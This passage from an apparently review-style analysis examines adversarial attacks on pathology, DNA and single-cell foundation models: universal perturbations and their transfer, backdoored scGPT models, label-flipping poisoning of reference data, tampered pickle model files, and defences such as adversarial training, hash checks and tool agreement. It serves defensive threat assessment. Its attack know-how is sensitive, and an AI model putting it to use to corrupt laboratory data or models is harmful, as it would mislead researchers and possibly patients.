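They report only accuracies, but these limit what the transfer rates can be. UNI2-h lost 85.1 percentage points and Prov-GigaPath lost 47.7 on the same images. These losses add up to 132.8, so the pattern must have fooled both models on at least 32.8% of the images. The transfer rate to Prov-GigaPath is therefore between roughly 40% and 60%. The same calculation for Virchow2 gives roughly 65% to 90%.

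Random noise within the same limit barely reduced any model's accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because many values in the optimised pattern lie at the limit of plus or minus 20, whereas the random values were spread evenly between −20 and +20. The typical random change was therefore only about 58% as large as a change at the limit. A fairer baseline would have changed each pixel by either +20 or −20 at random. But this difference in size is probably far too small to explain why the optimised pattern reduced accuracy by 48 to 85 points while random noise had little effect.

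To make the pattern on several models, the researchers switched to a randomly chosen source model every eight steps. As the pool of source models grew, the damage to models outside it became broader and more even, while the damage to each model inside it became smaller.

### A new dataset and a narrower attack

Wang and colleagues also applied the finished pattern to a different dataset, images of six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. This directly tested transfer to a new dataset and, for every model except the source, to a new model as well. Accuracy fell by about 20% across the models, a much weaker effect than on the colorectal images. The classes had changed along with the tissue, so it is unclear how much of the weakening came from the new images and how much from the new task.

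The researchers compared the universal pattern with two more specific attacks on UNI2-h, which used the classifier's output and the correct labels.

| Perturbation made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% (same class) |
| All nine classes | 14.10% | 12.27% |

A perturbation made for one image always fooled the model on that image but almost never on other images. FIMBA perturbations are also made for single samples, so they might fail on new cells even if a different perturbation would work on most of them.

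The universal pattern gives the attacker little control over which wrong label the model predicts. It spread the predictions over several wrong classes, and the spread differed between models.

### Shared biology or a shared grid?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers because independently trained models have learned similar ways to represent tissue. Another possible reason is that the models cut images into patches in similar ways. Wang and colleagues report that the pattern often looks like a grid because it lines up with the patch borders. The models generally use patches 14 pixels wide, so a pattern that exploits the borders in one model could do the same in another, whatever the images show.

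The study can't separate these explanations. It included no convolutional networks, which don't divide images in this way, and the researchers leave those for future work. Testing the pattern on a transformer with 16-pixel patches, or shifting it by half a patch, would help separate them. Some of the models also share a developer (three come from Bioptimus and two from Paige), but UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath come from three different developers.

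By contrast, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, attacked three models that each combine all the patches of a whole tissue slide into one embedding. Changing a single patch, about 0.1% of a slide, by at most 4 on the pixel scale cut tumour detection accuracy from 98.32% to 41.78% for TITAN and from 84.31% to 51.34% for CHIEF. This is a repeated attack, because the researchers had full access to each foundation model and computed new perturbations for each. But the attack did not use the classifiers that made the final predictions, so an attacker with a public foundation model may be able to disrupt a laboratory's private classifier without seeing it.

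### A defence tested with borrowed attacks

Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, tested whether adversarial training protects a model against perturbations made on other models. They used microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients, with a pixel limit of 8. Three of their five networks had ordinary training and two had adversarial training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two versions of the ResNet-50 network lost to perturbations from the same three sources.

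| Source of the perturbations | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-50 | 32.21 | 1.56 |
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | 54.06 | 2.59 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | 20.09 | 3.63 |

The defence clearly worked against transferred perturbations. In the last row, perturbations from the defended source did the least damage to the ordinary network and the most to the defended one, though even that damage was small. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained image classifiers share weaknesses. Attacking the defended ResNet-50 directly lowered its score by 9.54 points, so a test with only transferred perturbations would have overstated its robustness.

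Adversarial training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from about 80% to 66%. Transferred perturbations lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by an average of 31.71 percentage points across all sources, and the defended network's by 2.33. If every error is equally serious, the defended network makes fewer errors overall only when an attacker has altered nearly half of the images or more, so a laboratory that expects few attacks would be better off with the ordinary network.

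Malik and colleagues used the same dataset and type of perturbation throughout, so their experiment does not show whether the protection would extend to images from another hospital. Liu and colleagues tried a defence that needs much less computation, adding random noise of at most 1 on the pixel scale to every patch. This made the attacks less effective without harming performance on unattacked images. An attacker who expected this defence could look for perturbations that still work after noise is added, as CW-EOT does for face images.

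### The same attacks on five DNA models

DNA foundation models learn from sequences of the letters A, C, G and T. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five of them on 26 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start reading a gene. They then attacked each model with TextFooler, BertAttack, PGD and FIMBA. The first two come from research on written language. TextFooler finds the pieces of text that matter most to a prediction and replaces them with similar ones, while BertAttack uses a language model to suggest the replacements.

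The attack success rate here is the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

| Attack | DNABERT-2 | NT | NT2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 96.23% | 99.87% | 99.56% | 99.57% | 99.75% |
| TextFooler | 92.37% | 96.69% | 96.56% | 99.54% | 88.45% |
| PGD | 38.28% | 38.23% | 34.41% | 36.57% | 47.94% |
| FIMBA | 39.94% | 37.66% | 36.50% | 41.06% | 30.35% |

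Luo and colleagues ran each attack separately on each model and did not report trying one model's altered sequences on another, so these are repeated attacks. Even a repeated attack can succeed on one dataset and fail on a similar one, which the averages do not show. On five datasets about gene regulation in mice, PGD's success rates against HyenaDNA were 0%, 4.35%, 2.65%, 90.99% and 90.18%.

The researchers have published their altered sequences, so it would be easy to test whether the two language attacks transfer. PGD makes continuous changes, so its results probably don't correspond to any real DNA sequence that could be given to another model.

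NT and DNABERT-2 divide DNA differently, which could affect transfer. NT reads blocks of a fixed length, while DNABERT-2 uses pieces of varying length learned from data. Replacing one letter changes only one NT block if the blocks don't overlap. But if an attack on DNABERT-2 replaced a three-letter piece with a four-letter one, every later letter would shift by one place, changing NT's blocks from that point on. The altered sequence might then fool NT just because so much of its input had changed. Inserting a random letter at the same place would provide a baseline.

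### Protection against one attack and not another

Luo and colleagues also tested three defences: adversarial training on TextFooler examples; FreeLB, which perturbs the model's embeddings during training; and ADFAR, which combines adversarial training with the detection of unusual inputs. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after each attack, averaged over the five models.

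| Defence | TextFooler | BertAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.0% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training | 37.1% | 1.2% | 75.6% |
| FreeLB | 33.3% | 2.0% | 77.0% |
| ADFAR | 49.8% | 7.3% | 69.9% |

Adversarial training on TextFooler examples helped considerably against TextFooler and somewhat against PGD, but did almost nothing against BertAttack. This is surprising because BertAttack resembles TextFooler much more than PGD does. BertAttack may be so strong that a moderate gain in robustness makes no visible difference. Either way, a laboratory could not assume that a model trained to resist one kind of substitution attack would resist another.

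Luo and colleagues then trained the models on GenoAdv, a collection of examples made with several attacks on several models. They report a 34.71% improvement over training on TextFooler examples alone, but the absolute gain was small. Average surviving accuracy rose from 1.2% to 2.5% against BertAttack and from 37.1% to 37.6% against TextFooler, and fell from 75.6% to 75.2% against PGD. The results don't separate the benefit of examples made on other models from that of examples made on the defended model, so they don't show whether one model's examples can protect another.

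Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) attacked three DNA models separately in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*. They warn that the success rates of near 100% may include sequences whose biological function had changed. Replacing single letters did the most damage but was also the most likely to alter a sequence's meaning. They therefore also used back-translation, which changes a gene's letters but not the protein it encodes. For example, it can replace GAA with GAG because both stand for the amino acid glutamate. These attacks preserved meaning best but were less effective.

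### What a single-cell study could copy

These percentages cannot be used as estimates for cell annotation. The pathology models had similar designs and all received the same pixels, but annotation tools can differ in which genes they use, how they scale expression values and which labels they assign. The methods are more useful than the percentages, although some depend on the type of data.

| | Pathology images | DNA sequences | Gene expression |
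|---|---|---|---|
| One input value | Colour at a point in a grid | One of four letters | Molecule count for a named gene |
| What models share | The pixel grid | The alphabet | Only the genes that both use |
| How to check that the meaning is unchanged | A pathologist can look | For genes, compare the encoded protein | No agreed test |

A shared grid does not remove batch effects. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 pathology models and found all of them sensitive to non-biological differences, such as those in laboratory procedures and scanners. Single-cell researchers would need to choose their second dataset at least as carefully as pathology researchers do.

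The search for a universal perturbation should also work on single-cell foundation models, since they produce embeddings too. A researcher could look for one set of gene changes that disrupts the embeddings of many cells in scGPT, then apply it to new cells in Geneformer. Training a small classifier for each model on the same labelled cells would give both models the same set of labels, as it did for the seven pathology models. This would not work for scType, which takes its cell types from a marker database.

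Random masking could be even more useful for cells than for images, because hiding a random share of the genes at each step would make the search less likely to rely on a few genes that another tool might discard. Attention dropping would help only with transformers.

Wang and colleagues could add the same small numbers to every image, but this noise pattern has no direct equivalent in an expression table, which contains counts of whole molecules. The simplest counterpart would be to add one molecule of each chosen gene to every cell. After normalisation, this perturbation would be much stronger in a shallow dataset (about 1.8 per gene in a cell with 2,000 counts) than in a deep one (about 0.7 with 10,000). PGD's tiny steps would also disappear when rounded to whole molecules. The language attacks used on DNA avoid this problem because they try discrete replacements, and a search over genes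 could do the same.

Malik and colleagues' defence would need a larger change to work on single-cell data. It trains the network to give similar embeddings to images from the same patient, because all of a patient's images share one diagnosis. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 56.97%, from 50.29% with adversarial training that ignored patients and slides. Cells from one donor belong to many types, so the same rule would train a classifier to confuse those types. A single-cell version would have to group cells of the same type from different donors, which requires reliable cell-type labels before training.

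## What the evidence means for a working annotation pipeline

An attack can harm a laboratory only if someone can get an altered file into its pipeline and the change survives until the labels are final. Suppose a laboratory downloads a public dataset of 10,000 blood cells and a pretrained model, normalises the data, labels the cells automatically and asks an expert to review the clusters. An attacker might alter the shared dataset, distribute a tampered model or query the laboratory's classifier. Only an attacker who alters the dataset without knowing which classifier the laboratory uses needs the attack to transfer between classifiers.

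### Three attackers and what each must know

| What the attacker does | What the attacker must know or control | Needs transfer between classifiers? | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a shared dataset | Which genes most tools use and how laboratories usually process the data | Yes, unless the attacker guesses the tool | Renormalisation, gene selection, expert review |
| Distributes tampered model weights | Which model the laboratory will download, and how to get a trigger into its cells | No | File hashes, fine-tuning, expert review |
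| Queries the laboratory's classifier | How to submit cells and read the labels, and how to alter the file the laboratory will analyse | No | Query limits, range checks, expert review |

An attacker who alters a shared dataset has to develop the perturbation on one classifier and hope that it works on others. But many laboratories use the same public tools, sometimes with the same pretrained model, so an attacker who guesses which model they use can download an identical copy and attack it directly. Suppose a direct attack fools a tool on 90% of cells, a transferred attack fools other tools on 20%, and 30% of the laboratories that download the dataset use the guessed tool. The average success rate across these laboratories is then 41% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%), even though the attack transfers poorly.

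Public files often contain both raw counts and processed values. A laboratory that renormalises from the raw counts discards any change made only to the processed values, but a change to the counts themselves is harder to remove. If an attacker adds three molecules of *ICAM1* to the B cell with 2,000 counts described earlier, its *ICAM1* value after normalisation rises from 0 to 2.77, while *MS4A1* stays at 3.04. Doubling every count in the cell would have no effect, because scaling cancels it.

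If the laboratory uses the dataset as its reference, the attacker can change the cell-type labels without altering the expression values. Dumitras and Pop call this label flipping in *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*. Most classifiers will learn the wrong labels if there are enough of them, so the attacker doesn't need to know which tool the laboratory will train.

An attacker who distributes a tampered model doesn't need the attack to transfer to a different classifier, because the laboratory runs the attacker's own model. Feng and colleagues describe two ways to deliver it: breaking into its host server or swapping the file during an unencrypted download. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into the laboratory's cells. That is difficult for an outsider but easy for a dishonest sequencing company, which Feng and colleagues list among the possible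 attackers.

A tampered model file can let an attacker steal or delete a laboratory's data, as well as mislabel cells. The CellTypist model that Vashagh and Vashagh tested, for example, is a pickle file, a Python format that can run hidden commands when someone opens it. The risk may grow as AI agents take over routine analysis. An automated security report, Snyk's *single-cell-annotation* (2026), gives a medium risk rating to a set of instructions that tells an agent to download public CellTypist models and reference datasets. The rating reflects the agent's exposure to untrusted files, not evidence of tampering.

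An attacker who can query the classifier can test each change on the real target. The single-gene search in adverSCarial needs only the predicted label and can finish in little more than 100 classifier runs, so hiding the classifier's scores would not stop it. Limiting the number of queries would slow it. Few laboratories let strangers query their classifiers, so the most likely attackers are collaborators, employees and users of a shared web service. They would still have to alter the file that the laboratory analyses.

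Feng and colleagues also mention researchers who might alter their own data to support a false result. If they falsified only the labels, anyone who reran the annotation might notice. Altered expression values would produce the same false labels when the same tool was rerun, and in a different tool if the perturbation transferred.

### Single-cell tests are not yet routine in clinics

Recent reviews suggest that automated cell annotation has little direct influence on patients' treatment. *Multi-omics integration in malignant pleural mesothelioma* describes the cost, turnaround time and sample requirements of comprehensive single-cell analysis as incompatible with routine practice. *Single-cell Transcriptomics in Autoimmune Diseases* explains that accredited clinical laboratories would need standard analysis pipelines and external quality assessment programmes that do not yet exist. *Deciphering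 the Mechanisms Underlying Therapeutic Resistance in Cancer* also describes technical, computational and validation barriers to clinical use.

Research involving hospitals could change this. In January, 10x Genomics (2026) announced a study with Brigham & Women's Hospital to look for immune signatures of disease activity and treatment response in the blood of people with any of three autoimmune diseases. In June, the company announced a project with Cleveland Clinic to find biomarkers that predict how bladder cancer responds to treatment. LabMedica's *Collaboration Explores Clinical Use of Single-Cell and Spatial Technologies* (2026) reports a similar collaboration with Lausanne University Hospital.

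These projects search for biomarkers, so a wrong cell label would be more likely to waste research money than to immediately change a patient's treatment. It could still cause harm later if a diagnostic test relied on the result. Single-cell data may also influence decisions about individual patients in trials or specialist meetings before the method becomes routine.

### What repository checks can miss

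Dumitras and Pop warn that nobody knows whether public databases would detect deliberately modified sequences at submission. They describe how the main US sequence database wrongly labelled the gut bacterium *Gemmiger formicilis* as an alpha-proteobacterium around 2012–2013. Other databases copied the error, and scientists at meetings began to comment on the surprising abundance of alpha-proteobacteria in human stool. Someone corrected the error before it affected published results, but one public website still listed the old classification in April 2026.

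Their other example is contamination of human genome sequences with DNA from *Mycoplasma* bacteria. Diagnostic software often discards human DNA before looking for an infection. If the human reference contains *Mycoplasma* DNA, the software may also discard the evidence of a *Mycoplasma* infection.

Both examples concern sequence databases, and repositories of single-cell data may have different checks, but any check that covers only a file's format has the same weakness. It can confirm that counts are whole numbers and that cell-type names are on an approved list, but an expression table with three false *ICAM1* molecules in each B cell would still pass. Recomputing the counts from the original sequencing reads could expose the change, if the reads are available and the attacker did not alter them too.

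Both errors were also accidents. Feng and colleagues, Fievet and colleagues, and Vashagh and Vashagh ran their attacks as experiments on public data, and none of them describes a deliberate attack on a laboratory's cell annotation. This is only weak evidence that such attacks have never happened, because a successful one would probably look like an ordinary labelling mistake.

### Is the threat serious or remote?

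Dumitras and Pop argue that the threat is serious and "not hypothetical", because errors in sequence databases have already passed quality control and misled experts. Feng and colleagues describe research on backdoors as urgent, since laboratories routinely download models and data from outside. The single-cell experiments partly support these warnings, because they show that someone who can alter the right file can often change a label. Neither the experiments nor the database errors, which were accidental, establish that anyone wants to do this.

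No one in single-cell research argues the opposite case as strongly, but several findings support it. Katzir and Elovici argue from their image experiments that transferred attacks are much less dangerous than people believe. Clinical use is limited, which reduces both the possible harm and the attacker's likely reward. Someone with access to a laboratory's files could also make money more easily by stealing data or demanding a ransom.

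Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined 274 publications and found that about 90% of the adversarial tests used deep learning models trained on images. They explain that adversarial attacks are designed to preserve what a person sees, which suits images better than tables. An attacker therefore cannot simply reuse an image method on gene counts, which supports the view that the threat is remote. But the shortage of tests on other data also means there is less evidence of safety.

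An outsider's attack on a typical research laboratory therefore seems unlikely at present. Misconduct by an insider and tampering with popular downloads are more plausible, and neither requires an attack to transfer between classifiers. Outside attacks could become more likely if approved tests began to use automated labels, because a wrong label could then decide who received an expensive drug or whether a trial succeeded.

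### Ordinary variation already causes large errors

Naziri (2025) fine-tuned four single-cell foundation models on three datasets for a thesis at York University in Toronto, *Foundation Models for Analyzing Single-Cell RNA Sequence data*. The table shows the models' F1 scores in percent, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Model | Leukaemia patients and healthy donors | Blood | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
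| Geneformer | 82.3 | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| scBERT | 74.2 | 79.3 | 91.7 |
| scFoundation | 80.8 | 77.6 | 91.6 |
| scGPT | 80.5 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

A different model came first on each dataset, and scBERT's score varied by 17.5 points. Overall scores also hid failures. On the leukaemia dataset, scGPT scored above 90% for healthy donors but below 75% for patients whose cancer had returned. Naziri suggests that this is because the models were pretrained mostly on healthy cells. Unfamiliar donors alone cannot explain the gap, because Naziri never divided a donor's cells between the training and test data, so the models had to label cells from new people in both groups. For some cell types, the F1 score was already zero, so an attack could not lower it.

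Random noise can have an effect of similar size. *Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2025) added Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve) to the expression values of 20% of the cells in a myeloid dataset. Accuracy fell by 11% for scGPT and SCMAMBA-2, and by 8% for Geneformer. If the noise affected only test cells and these are percentage points, scGPT would have lost about 55 points on the noisy cells (11 divided by 0.2), a severe failure that the overall figure makes look mild.

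The researchers attribute Geneformer's smaller loss of accuracy to its use of ranks. But Seurat's statistical method was 9% more accurate than Geneformer even without noise, so a laboratory could gain about as much accuracy by switching from Geneformer to Seurat as Geneformer lost to noise. Microsoft similarly found that, without fine-tuning, Geneformer and scGPT grouped cells by type less well than conventional methods in data with batch effects.

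Outside single-cell research, *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* (Duan and Zhang, ICML 2026) reports 2,128 experiments on 11 models that handle proteins and electron microscope images of molecules. One of them, GearNet, predicts a protein's function from its three-dimensional structure. Realistic errors in the structure, such as slightly misplaced atoms, lowered its accuracy by 6–15%, while the older tool BLAST was mostly unaffected. The comparison is a little unfair because BLAST compares sequences, which misplaced atoms do not change.

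GearNet was even more sensitive to how the software processed the structure. It represents a protein as a network of neighbouring parts, and changing the rule for what counts as a neighbour altered this network. In the worst cases, a 1% difference cut GearNet's score from 0.7 to 0.1.

An ordinary problem can do more damage than a deliberate attack. CryoDRGN reconstructs a molecule in three dimensions from many images. The PGD attack left its resolution at 3.5 ångströms, even at the highest severity tested, whereas shifting the images worsened it to 64.66 ångströms. The two severity scales are not equivalent, but the result shows how combining many observations can protect against small changes to each one. A majority vote over a cluster of cells may give some of the same protection.

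The main difference between noise and an attack on annotation is how the errors are distributed among cell types. In the laboratory's dataset of 10,000 cells, an 11-point fall in accuracy from noise means 1,100 extra errors, probably spread over many cell types. An attacker who gets 30 B cells labelled as a rare type with 20 cells lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, but makes the rare type look two and a half times as common as it is. This could change a study's conclusion, yet it would be hard to notice in an overall accuracy score.

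Ordinary variation also makes an attack harder to recognise. According to *Personalised immunotherapy strategies informed by single cell profiling in thyroid cancer*, groups that process the same raw data differently can disagree about more than 30% of clusters of malignant cells. A laboratory would therefore have little reason to suspect an attacker if one cluster had an unexpected label.

### File hashes and range checks

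As with backdoored models, checking a file's hash can reveal changes made after its release but not before. Feng and colleagues note that single-cell researchers often skip this check, although it is routine for software updates. The hash should come from a separate trusted source, because someone who breaks into a server could replace both the model and the hash displayed beside it.

Range checks catch impossible values, such as those that fooled the neural network in adverSCarial. They take seconds. A laboratory should run them before scaling individual genes, while counts are still whole numbers and log-normalised values still have a fixed maximum.

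Tighter limits quickly become impractical. Suppose a laboratory flags any gene above its 99.9th percentile in normal cells. With 2,000 genes, a normal cell would have two flagged genes on average, and if the genes varied independently, about 86% of normal cells would have at least one. The limits therefore have to be loose. Even the tight limits would pass a gene raised to its 99th percentile. The values that *FIMBA* takes from real samples would also pass.

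Filtering the training cells, as *OmicsDefense* does, addresses poisoned data but cannot repair a model that was poisoned before the laboratory downloaded it.

### When two tools agree

Running two annotation tools protects against errors that only one of them makes. The protection is weaker if a perturbation transfers between them, because the second label is then no longer independent evidence.

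Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 cells and fools tool A on 800 of them. Suppose also that tool B labels the other 200 correctly, and that when both tools are wrong, they give the same wrong label half the time. The table compares a perturbation that fools tool B on 5% of the 800 cells with one that fools it on 50%.

| Result for the 1,000 altered cells | 5% transfer rate | 50% transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
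| Tools agree on the correct label | 200 | 200 |
| Tools agree on the same wrong label | 20 | 200 |
| Tools disagree | 780 | 600 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 9% | 50% |

Comparing the two tools' labels is worthwhile because it flags 600 cells even with a 50% transfer rate. But when the tools agree about an altered cell, their shared label is as likely to be wrong as right. An attacker who knows both tools can evade this check more often by searching for a change that gives both the same wrong label. Taking a vote among more tools has the same weakness if the perturbation works on most of them.

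The tools should therefore use different methods and reference data. Two classifiers trained on one poisoned reference dataset could agree because they learned the same false labels. A better pair might be a marker-based tool and a rank-based model trained on a different reference, but even that might not protect against every problem. In Duan and Zhang's protein experiments, renaming parts of a protein disrupted the model ESM3 but not ProNet, which relies more on structure, whereas large errors in the positions of atoms disrupted both.

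Comparing two tools can also produce many false alarms. If the tools disagree on 15% of the unaltered cells in a dataset of 10,000, the laboratory has about 1,500 cells to investigate even without an attack. Thirty altered cells would be easy to miss among them. The laboratory could first examine disagreements that would affect its conclusions, such as those involving a rare cell type.

### Votes, repeated runs and expert review

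Vashagh and Vashagh recommend reporting a cell's independent label alongside its voted label and flagging any disagreement, which shows that other cells have changed the result. Their CellTypist experiment supports this, because voted labels changed far more often in the context-sensitive cells, whose two labels disagreed at the start, than in the stable cells. The flag doesn't help if a perturbation has changed the independent label and the voted label matches it.

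Giving neighbours less weight also reduces the risk. In the pipeline built for CohortHijack, when neighbours counted twice as much as the cell's own prediction, removals changed the labels of 31.77% of the Paul15 targets for the support vector machine. Ignoring neighbours removes this risk, but the laboratory could then no longer use the vote to correct isolated mistakes.

Vashagh and Vashagh also suggest repeating the annotation on several subsets of the data and reporting how often each cell keeps its label. A cell with an unstable label could get a broader one, such as "T cell" instead of "CD8 T cell", or go to an expert. This addresses labels that depend by accident on which cells are in the dataset, for instance when a stricter quality filter removes some of them.

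Random subsets are much less likely to reveal what a determined attacker could do. If a label changes only when six particular cells are missing, a random 5% removal would include all six about once in 64 million attempts. The real chance is probably higher, because several different sets of cells may change the same label. A laboratory worried about an attack could run a targeted search on its most important cells instead. Neither method can restore cells that an attacker removed before the laboratory downloaded the file.

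An expert can catch labels that contradict the cells' markers. Raising *ICAM1* should not deceive a careful reviewer if the cluster labelled "endothelial" still expresses *MS4A1* and other B-cell genes. The same applies to the backdoor in scGPT if the altered cells keep strong markers of their true type. But an expert who reviews whole clusters may miss 30 altered cells scattered across the dataset. A majority vote could correct those cells if their neighbours are unaltered, so voting and review can each catch some errors that the other misses.

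Checking only the clusters with low confidence scores is risky, even when reviewers have little time. In Duan and Zhang's antibody experiment, the structure-prediction model AlphaFold3 gave consistently high confidence scores, while the next program's estimates of how well the antibodies would work varied widely. A cluster that determines the study's main result deserves review even if the classifier gives it a high confidence score.

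The expert also uses the same expression table as the classifier. In the *Gemmiger* case, scientists noticed the unusual result, but some discussed it as a biological finding. A laboratory could check a surprising cell type by measuring surface proteins on cells from the same sample or by staining the original tissue. An attacker who altered only the data file could not change those results.
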